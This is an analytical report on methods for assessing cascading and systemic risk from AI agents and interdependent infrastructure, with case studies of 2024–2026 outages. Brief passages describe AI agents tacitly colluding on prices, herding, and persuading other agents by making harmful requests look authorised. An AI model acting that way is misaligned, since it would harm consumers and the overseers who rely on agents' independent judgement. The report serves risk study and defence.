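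Economists have questioned whether the model adds anything to Leontief's. According to *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023), Dietzenbacher and Miller argued in 2015 that inoperability is just the ordinary Leontief result divided by normal output. If so, the model also assumes that every industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) points to general equilibrium models as an alternative, since they allow for nonlinear effects and for customers who switch to substitutes. For control rooms, it would be more useful to measure the weights directly, for example by timing repairs with and without phones.

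### Agent-based models

An agent-based model simulates individual decision-makers, called agents, which can be people, companies or AI agents. The analyst specifies the agents, what each can observe, the rule by which each acts, and the surroundings they act in. A computer then lets the agents act, round after round, and the behavior of the whole system emerges from their actions rather than being specified by the analyst.

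In the import line example, each region corrects a quarter of the gap every five minutes. Swings are not part of this rule, but when ten regions follow it, the flow swings by growing amounts. In a more realistic version, local power stations respond slowly, so no region can change its imports by more than 20 units in five minutes. The flow then alternates between 800 and 1,000 indefinitely, without exceeding the line's limit of 1,000. With a maximum change of 15 units, it ends up swinging between 825 and 975.

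The simple formula for the gap doesn't work once there is a maximum change, but a computer can still apply the rules just as easily. It can also give each region its own maximum, delay and staff, including some who ignore advice that contradicts what they heard five minutes earlier. Jackson and colleagues mention agent-based modelling as an option for AI risk because most current models describe a single point in time, while attackers and defenders adapt to each other, sometimes within a single attack.

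The rules are hard to know, and some researchers have avoided writing them by using language models as the agents. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe an experiment in which Larooij and Törnberg filled a minimal social network entirely with AI agents. The agents split into opposing echo chambers even though no algorithm recommended posts. Darius and colleagues also cite a study in which Paudel and Das simulated competing AI systems that set prices for charging electric cars. The systems scored between 0.14 and 0.45 on an index of tacit collusion, meaning coordination without any agreement, which Darius and colleagues regard as moderate.

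An experiment by Hansen and Lee shows why the choice of rule matters. They used language models to repeat a classic study of herding, in which traders hold private information but can also see what others do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reports that the models followed their private information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the finance professionals in the original study. When the researchers told the models to maximise profit, they began to follow the crowd when that was profitable, but also made more unprofitable trades by following it. Modellers therefore can't rely on a single herding rate, because the rate depends partly on instructions that each company writes for itself.

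### System dynamics

In system dynamics, the analyst specifies stocks (quantities that build up or run down) and flows (the rates at which stocks change) and links them in feedback loops. The method leaves out individuals but suits slow accumulation, which step-by-step chains represent badly.

For control-room staff who come to trust their assistant, the stock is the chance that they accept wrong advice, which starts at 0.2. If each quiet month removes 2 per cent of their remaining scepticism, the chance of acceptance after two quiet years is 1 − 0.8 × 0.98²⁴, or 0.51. The chance of an outage per storm has then risen from 0.01 to about 0.025, without any event to mark the change. If an outage anywhere in the country makes all staff cautious again and returns acceptance to 0.2, the system partly corrects itself, and how far trust can grow depends on how long the quiet spells last.

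Sharing an assistant lengthens the gaps between outages, because it concentrates them in fewer storms, about one in 15 instead of one in 10. Staff with a shared assistant therefore have longer to become complacent, and when the advice fails, it fails in all ten regions. Neither an event tree nor the beta-factor model would reveal this, because both treat the acceptance rate as fixed. The result depends on the assumption that outages make staff cautious again, and on the 2 per cent figure, which is a guess.

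### Interacting AI in scenarios

Darius and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, wanted to identify risks that arise from interactions between AI systems. They surveyed the literature, wrote two near-future scenarios, and drew the interactions in a diagram language they call Agentology, in which dashed arrows mark feedback. They classified each pattern by the kind of feedback behind it. The study lists 17 risks.

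One scenario is a power grid with AI agents at every level, from washing machines to cross-border trading. In its simplest pattern, a favourable weather forecast leads some trading programs to buy electricity. The price rises a little, other programs buy because it is rising, and trade press reports of the trend set off more buying. The bubble ends when a power station fails or traders take their profits. In a second pattern, pricing programs learn that rivals will match an increase, and they raise prices together. The two patterns can reinforce each other. A more complicated version mixes trend-followers with contrarians, who bet against the trend, and manipulators, who fake the start of a trend to profit from the followers.

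The other scenario concerns welfare benefits. One agency's system wrongly labels a claimant high-risk, and other agencies' systems copy the label until their agreement looks like confirmation. Officials investigate people with the label more often, and so find more violations. Claimants start to avoid the agencies, and the systems treat the drop in applications as a drop in need. Darius and colleagues base this partly on real cases such as SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system that was used only in poor neighbourhoods. They present the scenario as a chain of six stages with feedback arrows, from the first label to the fragmentation of society. This suggests that even people looking for emergent risks find a sequence the clearest way to explain them.

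The diagrams show where feedback might occur, but not whether it is strong enough to matter. For example, Darius and colleagues describe contrarians as stabilising. Suppose the price is d above its normal level, trend-followers push it up by h × d in the next round, and contrarians pull it down by f × d. Then

next d = (1 + h − f) × d

With h at 0.3 and f at 0.5, the bubble shrinks by a fifth each round. If h rises to 0.6 and f stays at 0.5, it grows by a tenth each round. If h is 0.3 and f is 2.4, the contrarians overshoot, and the price swings above and below normal by a tenth more each time. The same diagram would fit all three cases. To trace how volatile electricity prices could lead to a blackout, an analyst would also need a model of the physical grid.

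### Reach, containment, coupling and a shared factor

By contrast, Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, put nearly everything into equations. They describe a fleet of AI agents by four features. *Reach* is the most harm an agent could do, and *containment* is how much harm its controls could prevent or reverse. *Coupling* is the network through which one agent's failure can spread to others. The *shared factor* is whatever affects all the agents at once, such as a common model.

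Reach and containment both depend on conditions. For each agent and each type of reversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee calculate

mismatch = (activation × reach) − (effectiveness × containment)

In their illustration, an agent has a reach of 1 and containment of 1.5. In calm conditions, activation is 0.3 and effectiveness is 1, so the mismatch is −1.2 and the controls are more than adequate. Under stress, activation rises to 2.2 and effectiveness falls to 0.4, so the mismatch becomes +1.6 even though nobody has changed the agent or its controls. An operator could use the same calculation for a control room where staff can easily check every recommendation on a normal day but not during a severe storm.

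The analysis of the shared factor uses the average harm per agent in the worst 5 per cent of cases, which bankers call expected shortfall. Suppose a shared fault strikes 3 per cent of the time and does 1 unit of harm to every agent, and each agent also does 0.15 units of harm on average by itself. The expected harm per agent is 0.03 + 0.15, or 0.18. In a very large fleet, the individual harms average out, and the shared fault is present in three-fifths of the worst 5 per cent of cases. The average harm per agent in those worst cases is 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75. Adding more agents cannot bring it below 0.75, whereas without the shared fault it would fall towards 0.15.

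Next, Nagaraj and Lee let the agents respond to one another. If each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own, all the figures grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − λ), the same form as in the loop between power and telecoms. With λ at 0.6, the floor of 0.75 becomes 1.875. Without a shared fault, responding to peers raises the average harm but creates no extra tail risk, at least in a large fleet.

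In the most surprising result, the agents have no model in common. Suppose λ is 0.1 in normal times but 0.6 under stress, because agents defer to one another more when they are unsure. If stress occurs 3 per cent of the time, the expected harm is 0.173, but the average in the worst 5 per cent of cases is 0.292. Buying from different suppliers would not close this gap, because the agents' mistakes are already independent. Splitting the agents into groups that face separate conditions narrows the gap slowly. With 16 groups, about a fifth of it remains. It is unknown whether AI agents defer more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee call this assumption a conjecture and propose testing it by repeating the herding experiment with tighter deadlines or conflicting information.

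Agents can also be coupled through persuasion, which network engineers would overlook. One agent can compromise another through a shared password, or persuade it by making a harmful request look authorised. If each compromised agent infects 0.8 others on average by technical means, an outbreak dies out. If it also persuades 0.4 others, the total is 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches 31 per cent of the fleet. The two numbers can be added only if a persuaded agent can also pass on the technical compromise. If it can pass on only the persuasion, the outbreak in this example still dies out.

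Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only taking dangerous powers away from the agents or reducing their shared exposure can lower the floor for irreversible harm, and that monitoring cannot. This follows largely from their assumption that review comes too late to stop an irreversible action. They acknowledge that review would help if it could sometimes block one. A second engineer who has to confirm each recommendation can sometimes block such an action.

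Nagaraj and Lee also ran simulations, in which a fleet of 2,048 agents gave 0.752, close to the formula's 0.75. But the simulation and the formula share the same assumptions, so the match confirms the algebra but doesn't test the theory. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this limit. They chose all the numbers for illustration and ask readers to treat the figures as "existence proofs of structure, not as forecasts".

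### Imposing the failure

US bank supervisors use stress tests to deal with crises too rare to predict. As Nagaraj and Lee describe these tests, supervisors apply a severe but plausible economic scenario to a bank's portfolio and ask whether the bank would survive. They have to defend the scenario as plausible, but they do not have to estimate how often it will happen.

A regulator could do the same with the ten grid operators by assuming that the assistant gives all of them wrong advice tonight. The regulator would then not need the 0.1 chance of wrong advice, which is the hardest number in the example to estimate. It could simply decide whether to tolerate a 7 per cent chance that wrong advice causes three or more outages and brings down the whole grid.

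The test has to include all the operators at once. Suppose the assistant goes offline, and each region imports an extra 50 units as a precaution while its staff work by hand. The import line is carrying 800 units and has room for 200 more. Each company tests its own plan, finds that the line can easily supply 50 units, and passes, but together the ten companies need 500. Ten separate tests can therefore each be correct about one company and still miss a national shortfall, just as ten separate risk chains can. A regulator can't rely on companies to fix this themselves, since Nagaraj and Lee find that firms deciding separately spend too little on prevention when failures can spread between them.

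A reverse stress test starts from the collapse and works back to its possible causes. Any three simultaneous outages would collapse this grid. From there, the regulator can calculate that wrong advice to all ten regions would cause three outages more often than not once staff accepted it about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the original example. Under the assumptions about quiet months, staff would almost reach that level in two years. Nagaraj and Lee consider reverse tests especially useful for AI agents, because analysts usually cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance.

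Operators can investigate some of these questions without a computer simulation. They can switch the assistant off for a shift in calm weather to see whether staff still know how to reroute power, or run drills in which it gives wrong advice. These exercises let operators observe how staff behave instead of assuming it, although staff may be unusually alert if they know it's an exercise.

A stress test does not show whether a remedy is worth its cost, because that depends on how often the failure happens. But a rough estimate of that frequency may be enough. If backup procedures cost $1 million a year and would prevent a $500 million loss, they pay for themselves as long as the chance of that loss is above 1 in 500 a year. Judging whether the chance is above that threshold is much easier than estimating the chance itself. A more serious limitation is that a test covers only the failure its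 designers chose. A regulator who tested only for wrong advice would not discover that ten pieces of correct advice can together overload the import line.

### Many parameters, few events

Simulations have more settings than anyone can check against historical records. An agent-based model that gives each of ten regions its own acceptance rate, response strength, delay and spare capacity has 40 settings, and the ten regions may never have all failed at once. *Who Should Pay for Interdependent Risk?*, a study of airport security, notes that agent-based simulations often combine detailed structure with rather ad hoc statistical assumptions. Jackson and colleagues contrast AI risk with flooding, where insurers can compare a model with flood records. Nobody can show that a model of an unprecedented catastrophe is right until the catastrophe happens, and the model is supposed to help prevent it.

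Even when an event does occur, several explanations may fit it. Suppose that after a storm the records show a power loss of 0.125 and a telecoms loss of 0.0625. The model above fits these figures with a direct loss of 0.1 and a feedback weight of 0.4, but it fits them equally well with a direct loss of 0.125 and no feedback. The difference matters because giving the repair crews satellite phones would cut the power loss by a fifth in the first case but would not reduce it in the second. Nagaraj and Lee describe the same problem for fleets of AI agents, where a hidden shared fault, a spreading failure and agents copying one another can all produce the same totals. They argue that more data of the same kind will not separate these explanations, and that doing so requires deliberately varying the connections. For the grid, that might mean giving satellite phones to half the crews for a season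 and comparing repair times.

Jackson and colleagues suggest not only comparing several models but also averaging them, with each weighted by its predictive skill, as weather forecasters and epidemiologists do. Weather forecasters can set such weights because they find out every day which models were right. Without outcomes, there is no sound basis for the weights, and agreement between models is weaker evidence than it appears if their builders all made the same assumptions. Disagreement between models can be more informative. Nagaraj and Lee compare a detailed model built up from individual agents with a simple statistical one based on a few observable indicators, such as how many agents share a model. In their artificial data, the indicators explained 95 per cent of the variation in risk when they captured every cause, but only 53 per cent when the researchers added a hidden one. A large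 gap between the two models would give a supervisor a reason to look for a connection that nobody has recorded.

Jackson and colleagues reply that agreement on which remedy works best may matter more than accurate absolute figures. The two-equation model partly supports this reply. Suppose an engineer can halve either telecoms' dependence on power, by adding batteries, or power's dependence on telecoms, by adding satellite phones. If a storm hits the power grid first, both remedies reduce the power loss equally, but batteries reduce the telecoms loss more. This is true for any weights at which the losses settle down, so the engineer can choose batteries without knowing the weights. But if the storm hits telecoms first, satellite phones are better, so the engineer still needs to know where the damage starts.

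Analysts can also find out which of the 40 numbers are worth measuring. Jackson and colleagues note that an inaccurate input matters less if varying it barely changes the result, and they suggest validating parts of a model when validating the whole is impossible. In the stress test with wrong advice everywhere, raising the acceptance rate from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the chance of losing the grid from 7 to 47 per cent, so that rate is worth measuring in a proper drill. Engineers can check the load on each line against ordinary operating records. How the parts behave together in a collapse remains untested, because operators can't black out a country as an experiment.

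## Real outages as tests of the chains and the alternatives

Real outages are the closest thing to such an experiment, but hindsight makes them a biased test of risk methods. It is fairer to ask what an analyst could have written the day before, using facts that someone already knew. The outages below range from ones where AI was a shared component to ones where no one has shown that it played any part.

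### Robotaxis in a San Francisco power cut, December 2025

At about 1:09 p.m. on Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit around 130,000 customers in San Francisco. About 21,000 still had no power on Sunday morning, according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets and blocked traffic.

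A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes asks staff to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to a statement reproduced by Stanford CIS, a law school research centre. But the requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog, and some answers came late enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports.

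An analyst could easily have written a chain for this beforehand, in which the power fails, a signal goes dark, a car is unsure and asks for help, the answer comes late, and the car blocks a lane. The steps and their order would have been right, but the analyst would probably have estimated the chance of a late answer from how often answers come late on ordinary days.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the staff can answer ten requests a minute and usually get five. Nearly every answer is prompt. If a power cut triples the requests to fifteen a minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes half an hour to reach the front of the queue. (A car that is already waiting doesn't send another request, so the size of the fleet limits the backlog.) The chance of a late answer has gone from almost 0 to almost 1, although no car or employee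 has become worse at the job. A chain for one car cannot show this, because the delay depends on how many requests the other cars send.

There may also have been a feedback loop. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first, which is hard with a system that treats each car as independent. It is not known whether blocked cars also sent more requests.

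The best tool here would have been a stress test that assumed a large part of the city had lost its signals and calculated whether the staff could keep up. This takes a few lines of arithmetic and three numbers that Waymo could have known: how many dark signals its cars would meet, how often the cars would send requests to staff, and how fast staff answer. STPA would also have led an analyst to the problem, because one of its four categories of unsafe control action includes actions that come too late. But it would not have shown how many requests the staff could handle.

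This problem was foreseeable, since power cuts are common. Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025) reports Waymo's explanation that it had set up the confirmation process during early deployment and was now adapting it to its current scale. The fleet had outgrown the procedure, which is a case of slow accumulation. Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, two experts quoted by Reuters, say operators should need extra permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

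It is unclear how much of the congestion the robotaxis caused, because the dark signals would have caused some without them and nobody has published a way to separate the two effects. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, while Waymo attributes the problem to the backlog. The remedy depends on the cause, because hiring more staff would not help a car that has lost its connection.

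The cars in this outage shared the same AI, and its requests for help added to the support staff's workload, but the AI did not cause the outage by making a wrong decision. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Waymo is responding with a fleet-wide update that gives cars information about a power cut so that they can proceed more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, though a mistake in the update would also reach every car.

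### Cloudflare's oversized file, November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One filter is a machine-learning model that scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot (an automated program). The model needs a file listing its "features", the traits it uses to make the prediction. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network so the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

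On 18 November 2025 that file brought down much of the network. The times below come from the post-mortem by Cloudflare (2025).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the access permissions on a database |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic starts to fail |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two internal services around the failing software |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the bad files |
| 14:30 | A good file is in place everywhere and most traffic recovers |
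| 14:40–15:30 | A backlog of people logging in slows the customer dashboard |
| 17:06 | All services work again |

The query that built the file did not specify which database it wanted. Once the permissions changed, it returned a second set of entries as well. The traffic software had reserved memory for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file had more than 200, and the software crashed. (Cloudflare also describes the file as having doubled, which alone would not have taken 60 features past 200.)

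A plain chain would have been adequate for the main failure. A system generates a faulty file, no check stops it, every machine receives it, the traffic software cannot load it, and websites become unreachable. Each step leads to the next without feedback and has a sensible conditional probability. The analyst would only have had to treat the file as one failure with thousands of consequences, not as thousands of separate machine failures. In a fault tree for "most traffic stops", the bad file would have been close to a cut set by itself, so the analyst could have seen the danger without any numbers.

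Analysts could have written the chain without knowing that a change of permissions would duplicate those rows, which none of them could reasonably have predicted. Anyone who knew the design could see that the file went everywhere within minutes and that the software had a fixed limit. Testing the software with an oversized file would have revealed the crash. Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as input from users, a barrier that works whatever caused the error in the file.

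The chain would have missed why the outage lasted so long. Engineers were changing the database one part at a time, so every five minutes the query might produce a bad file or a good one, depending on where it ran. With a quarter of the database changed, for example, three good files in a row would have come up 42 per cent of the time. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which looked to the engineers like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, went down at the same time by coincidence, which strengthened their suspicion. Changing the database gradually did not limit the damage, as it normally would, because each bad file still went to the entire network. It also made the mistake harder to find.

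Smaller cascades followed. Debugging tools that collect error information used so much computing power that they slowed the traffic that still worked. After the repair, people who had been unable to log in all tried again and overloaded the dashboard for another 50 minutes. A simulation or a recovery drill might have shown these effects, though neither would have been needed to see the main danger.

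Cloudflare was also running two versions of its traffic software, so the outage gives a small test of diversity. The newer version returned errors. The older one kept handling requests but gave each a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots also blocked genuine visitors. Customers on the older version who did not use the scores were unaffected. Diversity therefore helped, but the failures were not independent because both versions relied on the same file.

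The machine-learning model was a shared component, but it did not cause the outage. Its scores on the older software were wrong only because its input was wrong, and a list of blocked addresses could have crashed the newer software in the same way if the list had exceeded its size limit. The outage is still a warning to anyone who buys AI from two suppliers for safety. It affected services from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the network monitoring service ThousandEyes (2025). If ten grid operators had been split between those two suppliers, all ten might have lost their assistants at once, however different the models were.

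### Data centres leave the Virginia grid, July 2024

At about 7:00 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. Automatic switches disconnected the line and tried three times from each end to reconnect it. The arrester was still broken, so the attempts caused further faults, each of which briefly cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. Demand on the grid then fell by about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres.

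These details come from the January 2025 *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The review does not name the state, but PJM, the regional grid operator, places the event in the zone of the Virginia utility Dominion.

The data centres' own protection systems, not the utility's equipment, disconnected them from the grid and moved them to backup power. Many data centres had a scheme that counts voltage dips and, after three within a minute, typically keeps the data centre on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. NERC gives the times of the dips, so we can work out what the counters would have registered.

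| Dip | Seconds after the first | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 2 |

About 1,260 megawatts disconnected at the third dip and stayed off for hours. A counter set to four would have delayed the disconnection by only about five seconds. A counter set to five would not have triggered it at all, nor would one set to three if the utility had spaced its attempts further apart.

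Before the event, a grid engineer's chain would probably have been that a line develops a fault, the protection fails to clear it, other equipment disconnects, and customers lose power. But NERC found that the protection detected and cleared every fault properly, the longest in 66 milliseconds. The whole event therefore happened on a branch that an engineer using this chain would have considered safe. Planners had also prepared for power stations to disconnect suddenly, not customers. When customers disconnect, voltage and frequency rise.

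Chains for individual data centres would have been no better, because losing any one of them is trivial for a regional grid.

STPA suits this case best. The utility's switches and the data centres' counters were controllers acting on the same grid, and each was sensible by itself. The switches reclosed repeatedly because many faults clear within moments. The counters, according to Power Magazine, had "no awareness of standard utility reclosing practice". An analyst who drew both in one control structure and asked what happens when an action is repeated in quick succession would have had a good chance of finding the clash. A simulation could then have estimated the size of its effect, but only with the data centres' settings. NERC recommends requiring large customers to supply models of how their equipment responds.

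A model of shared suppliers could have missed the danger, because the data centres' backup systems came from various manufacturers. The systems also had several designs, but the data centres shared a counting rule that works with more than one design. Slides in NERC's *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025) call this rule "3 strikes you're out".

The event did little harm. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, just above the normal 60, and operators brought the voltage down by switching off equipment that supports it. But according to PJM, about 1,500 megawatts disconnected again on 17 February 2025, and about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 per cent of the demand PJM was serving, disconnected on 22 July 2026. At 7:56 that morning, a mechanical failure took a line out of service, and 2,970 megawatts of data centres disconnected. The lost demand raised the voltage, which made another 1,099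 megawatts disconnect.

So the 2026 event contained a real cascade, in which each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of roughly 0.37 megawatts in the next. The ratio is rough because PJM's figures for the two waves add up to more than its total. It is well below 1, but it comes from a single event and could be higher in a region with more data centres or less voltage control. PJM's preliminary account also describes one fault, not a series, so the counters that explain the 2024 loss may not explain this one, and an analyst who had learned only from 2024 might have fixed the wrong setting. A stress test that removed every data centre in the zone, regardless of cause, would have covered both events.

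AI was at most part of the load. Data centres run many things besides AI, and NERC does not estimate AI's share. No AI system is known to have made a decision during any of these events. As AI increases demand for data centres, it increases the load that can disconnect from the grid at once.

### The airspace shutdown of 13 November 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November 2026, communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control US aircraft between airports. The government stopped departures across the country until 8:15 p.m. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) takes these times from the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) public account. Over three days the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in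 US ground stop* (2026).

The FAA found that about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds had overwhelmed ageing equipment. It traced them to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where its contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new router. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked both sites.

The parties disagree about who was at fault. In testimony on 1 December, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said the preliminary root cause was a "bad installation". ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that a fault in the main fibre-optic line had stopped the router from configuring itself properly. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary Juniper made the device,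 replies that the router worked as the installer had configured it.

None of these accounts involves AI, and on present evidence AI played no part in this outage. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column about AI and the November outages, attributes it to updates to old systems.

A simple step-by-step chain also describes much of this outage. A technician installs a device on a faulty line, the device fails to configure itself, it floods the network, the control centres lose reliable communications, and the FAA stops departures. Hanson notes that government investigators traced an earlier outage, which delayed 820 flights in 2009, to a router that a technician from one of L3Harris's parent companies had misconfigured. A chain based on that incident would have suggested some obvious barriers, such as refusing to install equipment on a line with a known fault or limiting how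 many connections a single device may attempt.

Adding up the risks from such chains would also have been reasonable. After the outage, the FAA switched off the function responsible on more than 60 other Juniper routers. Suppose each of 60 routers independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a flood each year. The chance of at least one flood in a year would be 5.8 per cent, close to the 6 per cent obtained by adding the separate chances. Since any one of the routers could stop the country's flights, the analyst wouldn't have needed to know how often two would fail together.

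The chance that a flood of messages at one remote site spreads to most of the country is the hard number to estimate. Bedford told Congress that the spread had come as a surprise, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026), and Hanson points out that L3Harris has not explained why it happened. A diagram of the network would show which centres the messages could reach, but not whether old equipment could handle them. The FAA could have investigated that on a test network by connecting the new device to samples of the old equipment over a deliberately broken line. That particular test is easy to recommend now that the fault is known, but testing each new type of device under poor conditions would not have required knowing the fault in advance.

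The shutdown was itself a safeguard, because keeping aircraft on the ground reduced the number that controllers had to handle with unreliable communications. An analyst who counted only crashes would record a success and miss the very large loss from cancelled flights.

### Security patches, the banks and the NSA

Other organisations had outages within days of the airspace shutdown. Microsoft's email and meeting services failed, customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had trouble with their accounts, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal communications system. The Washington Sun then reported that bank executives and NSA officials had told members of Congress that a rush to patch security flaws found by AI had caused the outages. According to *Inside the secret briefings* (Ibbetson, 2026), the report relied on three sources familiar with those private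 conversations.

Two pieces of evidence come from named sources. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, said publicly that real-time patching prompted by AI was causing recent banking glitches. The office of Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini (2026) that botched patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages (*'A failure of implementation'*).

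Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), by a small fact-checking site, rates two of three claims in the story as unproven and the third as misleading, and says that official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said there was no evidence that the incidents were linked. The explanation is therefore fairly well supported for Bank of America, whose own chief executive gave it, but disputed for JPMorgan and the NSA. Neither Moynihan nor Warner's office was talking about Microsoft.

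If patches were responsible, an ordinary chain could have given a single bank a useful warning. Suppose each patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something important. The chance of at least one breakage in a month is about 5 per cent with 50 patches and 63 per cent with 1,000. The chain for each patch is the same in both cases. The formula Murray and colleagues use for attack risk, which multiplies the number of attempts by the chance per attempt, also works here, as long as somebody updates the number of patches.

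Bank of America had good reason to update it. Forlini writes that the bank disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

The chance per patch may not have stayed the same, though. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit the same known flaws. If rushing doubles the chance that a patch breaks something, 1,000 patches have an 86 per cent chance of causing at least one breakage. Patches can also interfere with one another. An analyst could model this with system dynamics, treating untested patches as the stock, or simply track how the breakage rate changed as the workload grew.

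Slower patching isn't automatically safer. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse. An assessor who draws a chain from patch to outage therefore also needs one from unpatched flaw to break-in. In an invented example, one more week of testing prevents a 0.1 per cent chance of a $10 million outage, which saves $10,000 on average, but allows a 0.1 per cent chance of a $100 million break-in, which costs $100,000 on average. Whatever the figures, an assessor who drew only one of the chains could recommend the wrong policy.

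To explain outages at several banks at once, the analyst needs a common-cause model. An AI tool that finds flaws in widely used software gives many banks the same urgent work in the same month, so their outages could coincide even if the banks installed different patches and were not connected. AI would then have contributed by adding to the maintenance staff's work, not by failing itself. If the banks had all installed the same faulty patch, the patch would be the common cause. Each bank's change records would help show which of these happened, if either did.

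The timing of the six outages that week (the airspace shutdown, Microsoft, the NSA and the three banks) proves little by itself. Suppose fifty large organisations have outages that make national news, at random and independently. If each has one a year, a week with six or more would occur in about one year out of 40. If each has two a year, such a week would occur in about every other year. Whether the six outages need a common explanation therefore depends on a base rate that nobody in the public argument has stated. Journalists may also report smaller outages once the public is worried, which would raise the count without any change in the systems.

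### What each tool needed to know

The table sets the chains against the most useful alternative for each outage, and shows who had the necessary information beforehand.

| Outage | How far a plain chain gets | Most useful addition | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Right steps, but a badly wrong chance of delay | Stress test of the whole fleet | Waymo |
| Cloudflare | Nearly the whole main failure, but not the recovery | Trial with an oversized file | Cloudflare |
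| Data centres | Stops where the fault clears | STPA, then simulation | The utility and many data centre owners |
| Airspace | Right steps, but an unknown chance of spreading | Trial on samples of the old equipment | The FAA, its contractor and the manufacturers |
| Bank patches | One bank's risk, if the number of patches is current | Common-cause model for several banks | Each bank, for itself |

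The more mathematical models of dependence would have added little in most of these cases. A β estimated from Waymo's ordinary days would have been close to zero, because late answers were presumably rare and unconnected, but during the power cut many answers were late at once. A β averaged over both conditions would have been too high for ordinary days and too low for the power cut. A copula fitted to the same data would have had the same problem. A map of connections would have been useful mainly for finding what Cloudflare's services and customers depended on. In Virginia it would have shown where the data centres joined the grid but not how they would react to a dip in voltage.

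Hindsight exaggerates the usefulness of STPA more than that of the other methods. An analysis of the Virginia grid would have produced a long list of unsafe control actions, and the one about repeated reconnection might have been somewhere in the middle. It is easy to pick out now that 1,260 megawatts have left the grid. This objection applies less to stress tests that assume an obvious event, such as a citywide power cut or the loss of every data centre in a zone, than to those that assume a particular fault.

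Who has the information may matter more than the choice of method. Waymo and Cloudflare could have run their tests without asking anyone. In Virginia, the utility knew its reconnection sequence and the data centres' owners knew their settings, so no method would have worked until somebody combined the two.

NERC put them together in its January 2025 review and warned that larger losses could follow, but that did not prevent further losses. Another 1,500 megawatts of load disconnected the following month, and the 2026 loss was about two and a half times as large. NERC's reliability standards did not cover data centres, so it could recommend changes but not enforce them. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards, with the first set due by 31 December. According to PJM, those will not specify which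 dips in voltage or frequency a data centre must ride through. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.
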